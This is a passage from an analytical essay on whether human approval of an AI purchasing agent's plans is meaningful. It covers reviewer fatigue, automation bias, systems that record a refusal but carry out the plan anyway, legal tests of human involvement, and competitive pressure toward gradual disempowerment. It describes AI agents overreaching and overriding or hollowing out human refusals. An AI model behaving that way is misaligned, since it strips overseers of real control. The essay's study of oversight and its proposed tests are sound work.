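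Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask of them. Worse, having a human overseer can make a flawed system look acceptable and shift the blame to whoever signs off. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system. For the city, this would mean measuring the head of procurement's detection rate before relying on it.

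How people respond to approval requests already matters in practice. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agent systems in 2025. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

### What might make approval more careful

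Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, from forced breaks to prompts for reviewers to state what would change their minds. Few have direct evidence from people approving an agent's actions.

**Judging before seeing the prediction.** In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These changes corrected 29 wrong answers and made 38 right ones wrong, so bad advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of all assessments. The rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher, because many of the 560 assessments came with correct advice. The 7% therefore isn't comparable with the radiologists' much worse results.

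Regardless of these figures, judging first also records an answer that the prediction hasn't influenced, and the city can train the predictor on that answer. Judging first suits spot-checks, for which Dai recommended blind review, but it is harder with a plan that covers 5,000 purchases. Before opening the draft, she could still write down her spending limit and three things she would refuse.

The city could slip test cases, orders with known flaws, into her reviews and count how many she catches. This is the most direct way to measure d in the formula above. It may also improve detection by making bad orders less rare, as the visual search results suggest. If her true detection rate is 50%, an estimate from 100 test cases would usually be within ten percentage points of it.

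A test order must never go through, even if she approves it, and the predictor shouldn't treat the test cases as a sample of what the agent really proposes. The cases will also contain only flaws that someone thought of. If she is good at spotting missing repair services and the city keeps testing her on those, it will overestimate how well she spots everything else. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on refusals will refuse more good orders.

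**Fewer and larger decisions.** The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but Yan's experiment shows that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. The group had chosen "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, while people without rules approved 40.3%.

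Perhaps setting rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risks. The comparison of approval rates is not a clean experiment, because Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, and people in that group saw only the actions their own rules sent back. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that attention saved on one request goes to the next. Grouping related purchases into a plan may help for a different reason, because the approver can see a combined effect that no single order reveals.

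**Rotation and breaks** are sensible responses to fatigue, but their effect is limited. Even if a break had fully restored Anthropic's testers to their early performance, they would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Rotation could help more with skill loss if it meant that the head of procurement and her staff regularly made some purchases from start to finish without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such exercises, which would also give the city unassisted decisions to compare with the predictor's.

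**Time to think.** Hossain's volunteers took longer with the displays that led to better decisions, but they also had more to read, so the extra time may not explain the improvement. Those who saw the combined effect decided faster than those who saw the plain log, and approved fewer bad requests. In the pathology study, time pressure left the rate of harmful changes at about 7% but made the errors larger. More time probably helps when she has something to investigate and a way to do it, such as calling the schools about the laptops. A compulsory 30-second wait before she can click "approve" gives her nothing to investigate and no way to do it.

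### Why rapid prompts are a poor guide to slow reviews

A Claude Code user faces dozens of approval prompts while trying to finish something else, and refusing one may delay her own work. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action. By contrast, a head of procurement who reviews ten random files a year, with a whole day for each, isn't in the middle of the purchase, can call the supplier, and hasn't just approved 50 others. The 13.6% and 5% figures therefore probably understate what the head of procurement would catch.

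Other problems remain or get worse. If few purchases are bad, her ten checks a year will rarely include one. She may forget what bad orders look like, and prices and suppliers will have changed since she last bought anything herself. She will also miss any defect that nothing in the file points to, however long she reads.

Slow, expert judgment doesn't protect the reviewer from automation bias either. The radiologists were trained specialists reading one mammogram at a time, and wrong suggestions still misled even the most experienced of them in many cases. So when reviews are rare, hiding the agent's choice until she has made her own may matter more than any remedy for fatigue.

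## When a human decision has influence and when it is a formality

Suppose that over a year the agent sends the head of procurement 200 purchasing plans and correctly predicts that she will accept each one. She studies every plan and means every answer. The city would have bought the same things if nobody had asked her.

### Two systems with the same record

Those 200 answers gave her influence only if a refusal would have changed what the system did. System A would have dropped the plan, while System B would have filed her refusal, carried out the plan and gone on predicting as before. Because she agreed every time, both systems leave the same plans, signatures and purchases behind. No number of agreements could help an auditor distinguish the two systems, because a yes is equally likely under both.

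The table sets out four rules the city might be using. The first column of results is the only one it has ever observed.

| Rule | Predicted yes, she says yes | Predicted yes, she says no | Predicted no, she says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her answer decides | Goes ahead | Stops | Goes ahead |
| Both must be yes | Goes ahead | Stops | Stops |
| Either yes is enough | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
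| The prediction decides | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Stops |

System A follows one of the first two rules, and system B follows the last. Under the third rule, she can start a purchase that the agent would have rejected, but she can't stop a purchase.

Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) describes a man, Jones, in a similar position. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and steps in only if Jones is going to decide otherwise. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, so Black never steps in. Frankfurt suggested that Black might predict the choice from a twitch of Jones's face, and allowed that a machine could take Black's place. System B resembles such a machine, except that it ignores her decision instead of changing it.

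Frankfurt concluded that Jones is fully responsible for what he did. He was arguing against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. People seem to invoke this principle when they say "I had no choice", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020). If Frankfurt is right, the head of procurement can deserve blame for approving a bad plan under system B, even though her refusal would have changed nothing. But Frankfurt also wrote of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him." So she can be responsible for her answer without having any influence over the purchase. Frankfurt proposed instead that people are not responsible for an action if they did it only because they couldn't do otherwise, which would excuse her if she signed only because she knew that B ignored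 refusals.

Frankfurt's conclusion remains disputed. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply, the "flicker of freedom", that Jones could at least have avoided giving the sign Black was watching for. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that the Jones story should not change anyone's mind about responsibility. Under system B, the head of procurement has this flicker of freedom because she can refuse and have her refusal recorded. Her refusal may matter for her reputation, but it doesn't stop the plan.

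A decision can still have influence when there is a backup. David Lewis's *Causation as Influence* (2000) proposes that one event influences another if changing whether, when or how the first happens would change whether, when or how the second happens. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. But a heavier rock from Suzy would have broken it differently, while a heavier one from Billy would have made no difference. Under system A, the head of procurement is like Suzy. A refusal stops the plan, a late yes delays it, and a yes with a condition alters it. Under system B, she could change her answer in any of these ways without changing the purchases.

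In *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980), the political theorist Brian Barry divided a person's chance of getting what she wants into luck, which is the chance she would have had without trying, and decisiveness, which is what her trying adds. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, she gets her way on 95% of plans under system B, all of it through luck. Under system A she gets her way on every plan, with 95 percentage points from luck and 5 from decisiveness. Better predictions reduce her decisiveness even under system A, and a perfect predictor would reduce it to zero.

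If the predictor were infallible, the two systems would be hard to distinguish even in theory, because system B would never have a refusal to override. If she wanted a different plan, the agent would have predicted that and drafted a different one, so her wishes would shape every purchase even though her answers had no effect. The city has no such predictor. A predictor with a 1% error rate would be right 200 times in a row about 13% of the time, so the year's record doesn't rule out that error rate. A vendor could also alter even a perfect predictor, by accident or on purpose, and then only system A would still stop if she refused.

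### The case for relying on prediction

In arguing for the counterfactual loop, Christiano treats asking a human as a means to an end. To check when prediction is good enough, he proposes on Arbital that researchers record the circumstances of a decision and work out what a person would conclude after long deliberation. They would then test whether the AI or a human deciding on the spot comes closer to that conclusion. If the AI comes closer, he thinks the objection to automated decisions "becomes substantially weaker".

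He thought a counterfactual loop that passed the test would be a legitimate response to the most common human rights concerns about autonomous weapons, though he worried more that such weapons would make killing cheap and less risky. If predicted approval could be acceptable for weapons, it is hard to see why a person should have to sign off on routine purchases such as printer paper.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that the system's outcomes be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. Neither condition requires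 anyone to approve each action.

Tracking has to hold in circumstances that could have arisen, not only in those that did. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees doesn't track the wishes of someone who happens to want 20 degrees. This counts against system B, which receives a refusal from the head of procurement and changes nothing. Her refusal is strong evidence of her reasons, so a system that ignores it has stopped responding to them. An agent that rarely asks her could still satisfy the condition if it predicts well and adjusts when she does answer. The reasons that matter aren't always hers, however. If she likes a contract because the supplier is her cousin, a system that tracks the city's reasons should resist her.

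### The case for asking

John Rawls argued that principles of justice are fair if people would choose them without knowing their own place in society. Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court can't fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. An agent that relies on what the head of procurement would have accepted before the council cut her budget makes the same mistake.

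Dworkin also doubted that "you would have agreed" adds anything to the reasons for agreeing. If poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short, one may tell another that he would have agreed beforehand to throw in the hand. This is really a way of saying that throwing it in is fair. Likewise, if the agent bought the laptops because they were cheap and easy to repair, those facts may justify the purchase, but predicting her approval doesn't mean she authorised it.

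But Dworkin made an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. Whether the man would agree to a transfusion matters here, because he was already disposed to agree at that time and in those circumstances, and he loses nothing by not being consulted. A fresh prediction about today's order is more like this case than the painting. Unlike the unconscious man, though, the head of procurement is awake and can be reached by phone.

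Philip Pettit's objection applies whether or not the prediction is right. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome and holds that a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* describes a person facing several open doors, with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them. She can walk through whichever she likes, but only because the doorkeeper lets her, so he has "standby control". *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses not to. In Pettit's terms, the worker has latitude but not liberty.

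Under system A, the head of procurement can stop the agent. Under system B, that control belongs to the agent or whoever runs it, and she gets what she wants as long as the prediction matches it.

It is less clear whether this is domination in Pettit's full sense. He requires the dominating agent to know that it has the power to interfere, and a purchasing program may not know this, though a vendor does. He also reserves the serious complaint for interference with basic liberties, such as choosing where to live, whom to associate with and how to run one's own affairs. Choosing the city's road salt is part of her job, not one of her basic liberties. The objection is much stronger against an agent that manages someone's own money, messages or medical care. In the city, the residents have the most reason to complain. According to *Digital Domination* (2025), they are free in this sense when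 they hold "antipower", a reciprocal power over the people and institutions that govern their lives.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks the deeper wrong is being ranked below another person. He holds that only individual human beings can be ranked above or below one another in this way. This suggests that software could not subordinate the head of procurement, but the officials or executives who control it could.

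The philosopher Robert Sparrow uses Pettit's theory to argue that even a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate humanity, because people couldn't remove it. Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that nobody could remove God either. Anyone who would be glad if God existed must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises, perhaps the premise that people should never want to be dominated. This shows that non-domination is one value among several. However, Luck's comparison assumes perfect goodness, or at least reliable friendliness, while the city is choosing a predictor that is sometimes wrong.

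Another argument is that people often work out what they want by having to decide. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that people exercise judgment, and even moral preference, only in making choices. If so, an agent that handles every routine purchase leaves people with less of a considered view for it to predict. Experiments give this mixed support. Jack Brehm, in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), had women rate household goods, choose one of two to keep, and then rate them again. They rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. But Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that this pattern can appear even if choosing doesn't change preferences, because the choice also reveals a preference that the first rating measured poorly. The argument is more convincing for hard decisions, where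 the head of procurement starts with no view and reaches one by reading bids and arguing with colleagues.

### Two things people want from a decision

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, David Enoch (2017) thinks people value two different things when they value autonomy, nonalienation (living in line with one's deep commitments) and sovereignty (having the last say over certain matters). He thinks hypothetical consent can sometimes secure nonalienation, but not sovereignty.

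His example of sovereignty is a family dinner where his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments is at stake, and she may be right about what he would choose after more thought. But it is his dinner, and if he insists, his actual decision is the one that counts.

Nonalienation explains why hypothetical consent still matters. Enoch imagines two unconscious patients who would refuse a blood transfusion, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other only because of an anxiety he regards as foreign to himself. Overriding the first patient's hypothetical refusal goes against who the patient is much more than overriding the second's does. This also answers Dworkin's point that only the underlying reasons matter. The doctor doesn't accept Christian Science doctrine as a reason for anything, but she has a reason to withhold the transfusion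 because the commitment is the patient's own. A quite different commitment that led to the same refusal would give the doctor the same reason.

Enoch argues that a dictatorship that happened to govern in line with everyone's deepest commitments would have something in its favour, but would still be a dictatorship because the people would have no say.

He also mentions a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. A predictor that estimates only her answer to "May I borrow this?" would correctly predict a yes but miss her resentment at not being asked. The agent therefore has to predict separately whether the overseer would mind not being asked, which its training data may never have covered.

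She probably wouldn't mind this for most of the city's purchases. If she told the agent last spring to order stationery without consulting her, she used her final say to delegate those purchases. She actually consented to the arrangement, even though her consent to each box of pens is hypothetical. This is the best defence of the counterfactual loop against Dworkin and Pettit, but it holds only if she understood what she was delegating and can take it back. An agreement that nobody has revisited for ten years may no longer reflect what she would accept, like Monday's price for the painting.

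### Patients who can't be asked

Medical ethicists have argued about these questions for more than a decade. Because relatives predict patients' wishes imperfectly, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that hospitals develop a "patient preference predictor". It would use the known preferences of people with similar characteristics to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

Nathaniel Sharadin's *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence* (2018) compares predicting patients' preferences to a problem in law. If most of the spectators in a stadium got in without paying, any given spectator probably didn't pay. Yet courts are reluctant to find someone liable on that evidence alone, because it has nothing to do with what she did. A prediction of a patient's preferences from age, sex and religion seems to have the same fault. Sharadin concludes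 that people who think the legal problem is serious should worry about the medical one too.

Brian Earp and colleagues tried to answer this kind of criticism in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They suggested training a language model on the patient's own writings and earlier treatment decisions, so that its predictions would reflect her values and reasons. Marchegiani questions what such tools add, since they need good records to be helpful and those records would make them unnecessary. A separate problem is that a patient may care who decides. She might want her husband to make the choice even if a computer would guess her wishes more accurately. The predictor could estimate that preference too, and in some cases its most accurate advice would be to leave the decision to him.

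Enoch's distinction explains why prediction is less troubling here than in most settings. He thinks sovereignty no longer applies in the same way once a patient is unconscious, so the remaining aim is to avoid acting against her commitments, and a good prediction helps with that. When she wakes up, her sovereignty applies fully again. A doctor who overruled a conscious patient because the predictor was 95% sure of a different answer would be running system B. A patient who, while well, named her sister as her proxy has made a real decision about who decides, much as the head of procurement did with stationery.

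### What the law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. The EU's data protection authorities state in their guidelines that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

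The Court of Justice of the EU broadened what counts as an automated decision in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the lender would formally make the decision while the agency formally only advised.

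This reasoning fits predicted approval closely. If an official nearly always follows the agent's prediction of what she would say, a court could treat the prediction as the decision. However, SCHUFA involved two separate organisations. If the predictor were inside the official's own office, a court might instead ask directly whether her part was a token gesture.

Britain changed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify as meaningful involvement. The Act also permits most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations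 must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead governs the design of high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, and stop it. Software that ranks emergency calls is on the high-risk list, so the contract that the head of procurement wanted to treat differently would fall under Article 14. Ordinary purchasing is not on the list. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

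These privacy rules protect individuals, so none of them applies to buying road salt. Suppose instead the city uses the same kind of agent to decide 20,000 applications a year for emergency hardship grants, and an official reviews a random 1%.

| Rule | 1% checked after the decision | 1% held until the official decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | All 20,000 decisions are solely automated | 200 may count as human, and 19,800 do not |
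| UK law since the 2025 Act | Same classification, but mostly lawful with safeguards | Same, with safeguards for the 19,800 |
| AI Act, Article 14, if the system is high-risk | Helps with monitoring, but isn't enough alone | Allows override in 200 cases, but she must also be able to override and stop the rest |

Even the 200 held cases count as human decisions only if she has real authority over them and reviews them carefully. It would help if she decided before seeing the prediction, because then she couldn't rely on it.

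The privacy rules don't count influence through learning, which is nearly all that a 1% spot-check offers. That is reasonable from the applicant's side, because a better predictor in June doesn't help a family that the agent wrongly refused in March. The right to demand human intervention suits applicants better. But the people with the most reason to complain choose which cases are reviewed this way, so the cases aren't a random sample, and the city would still need spot-checks to learn how often the agent is wrong.

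Legal tests for oversight are also easier to meet on paper than in practice. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) object that the AI Act claims oversight is effective without giving evidence or clear requirements, so standards bodies have to work out what meaningful oversight is. They describe systems that include a person only to "check a box" and make no provision for that person's independent judgment. They also distinguish control, which people exercise before or during an action to prevent failures, from oversight, which often means finding and repairing failures afterwards. By these definitions, holding an action until a person has checked it is control. A city that only checks actions afterwards has oversight, and can't promise to prevent failures.

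### Whether competition removes the human step

Suppose the city starts with system A and everyone is content with it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect that this won't last. It argues that states and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers, and that people lose this leverage as AI takes over these roles. Any organisation that removes a slow human step gains an advantage over those that keep it, which then have to follow or shrink. This can happen without any AI deceiving anyone or seizing power.

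OpenAI co-founder John Schulman raised a similar concern in his 2023 talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Even if AI systems basically do what people intend, he sees strong economic incentives to give them more decision-making power, up to running whole companies. Companies run by AI might operate much faster than those run by people.

Competition would tend to remove the city's two kinds of human step with direct influence first and leave the late spot-checks, which affect only what the predictor learns. Late spot-checks on 0.1% of purchases take the head of procurement 167 hours a year, or about 0.6 seconds per purchase averaged over all purchases. Ratifying 200 plans takes most of her working year, and a 24-hour wait before payment can lose a bargain to a faster buyer.

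Late checks can also become rarer. If the city halves a 1% checking rate, nobody will notice much difference, but ten halvings bring it down to about 0.001%, Christiano's example rate. Each cut also makes the city's estimate of the agent's error rate less precise, so it becomes harder to find evidence that the last cut was a mistake.

One possible remedy, listed by Kulveit and colleagues, is to make human oversight mandatory for every competitor. Where such a law applies, no firm gains by dropping a step that all must keep. But rivals elsewhere may not face the same law, and firms can comply at the lowest cost by keeping the human signature and removing its effect. Competition under a weak law would therefore turn system A into system B. Manheim and Homewood cite the legal scholar Riikka Koulu's warning that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell".

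Agents that follow their overseers' wishes may still help push people out of decisions, because each overseer may have good reason to approve. Suppose two firms each earn 10 if both keep human review and 6 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that firm earns 12 and its rival earns 3. Each overseer does better by dropping review, whatever the other firm does. Agents that predict both overseers perfectly would therefore drop review at both firms, leaving each with 6 instead of 10. Better predictions wouldn't prevent this, but an enforceable agreement to keep review would, and both overseers would prefer one.

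History gives some reason to doubt that the process would be fast. Companies and governments have kept audits, double signatures and public tenders for generations, even though they take time, because lenders, customers and voters insisted. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that lenders and voters could insist because institutions needed them. Their argument is about incentives, and they don't measure how fast people would lose this leverage, so it supports monitoring the checking rate more than it supports predicting where that rate will end up.

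### Finding out which system the city has

The city should record whether each plan the approver refuses is stopped, goes ahead anyway, or comes back with different wording. If she hasn't refused anything, she can run a drill by refusing a few plans she actually likes, without telling the agent or the vendor. The drills should include expensive contracts, since a system might accept her refusals of pen orders but override her refusals of leases. If the system overrides 10% of refusals, ten drills have a 65% chance of revealing at least one override.

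The developers need a separate check for whether her answers influence the predictor through training. They can train one copy with her answers from the last quarter and another without them, then compare the copies' predictions on the same thousand cases. If the predictions are identical and her answers came after the purchases, her review of those files was a formality, however carefully she did it.

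**Who can change the checking rate.** If the vendor or the agent can lower the checking rate without her, she has influence only as long as they allow it, as with Pettit's doorkeeper. She should be able to raise the rate alone, but lowering it should require actual approval from her or the council. Predicted approval shouldn't count, because an error that makes the agent overestimate her trust in it would also lead it to predict that she wants fewer checks. The same approval requirement should apply to any change to the rule for handling refusals.

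**Whether people can withdraw the delegation.** Sparrow, as Luck reports, regards the ability to overthrow a government as citizens' ultimate check on its power. For a similar check in the city, the head of procurement needs to be able to take back one category of purchases or all of them, and residents need to be able to vote out a council that won't let her. A clause in the contract isn't enough if the city no longer has its own buyers, supplier accounts or price records. The city could test whether it can still buy on its own by purchasing without the agent for one week a year. If the test shows that hiring and training people would take eighteen months, she would have to accept any plan better than no purchasing at all until then.
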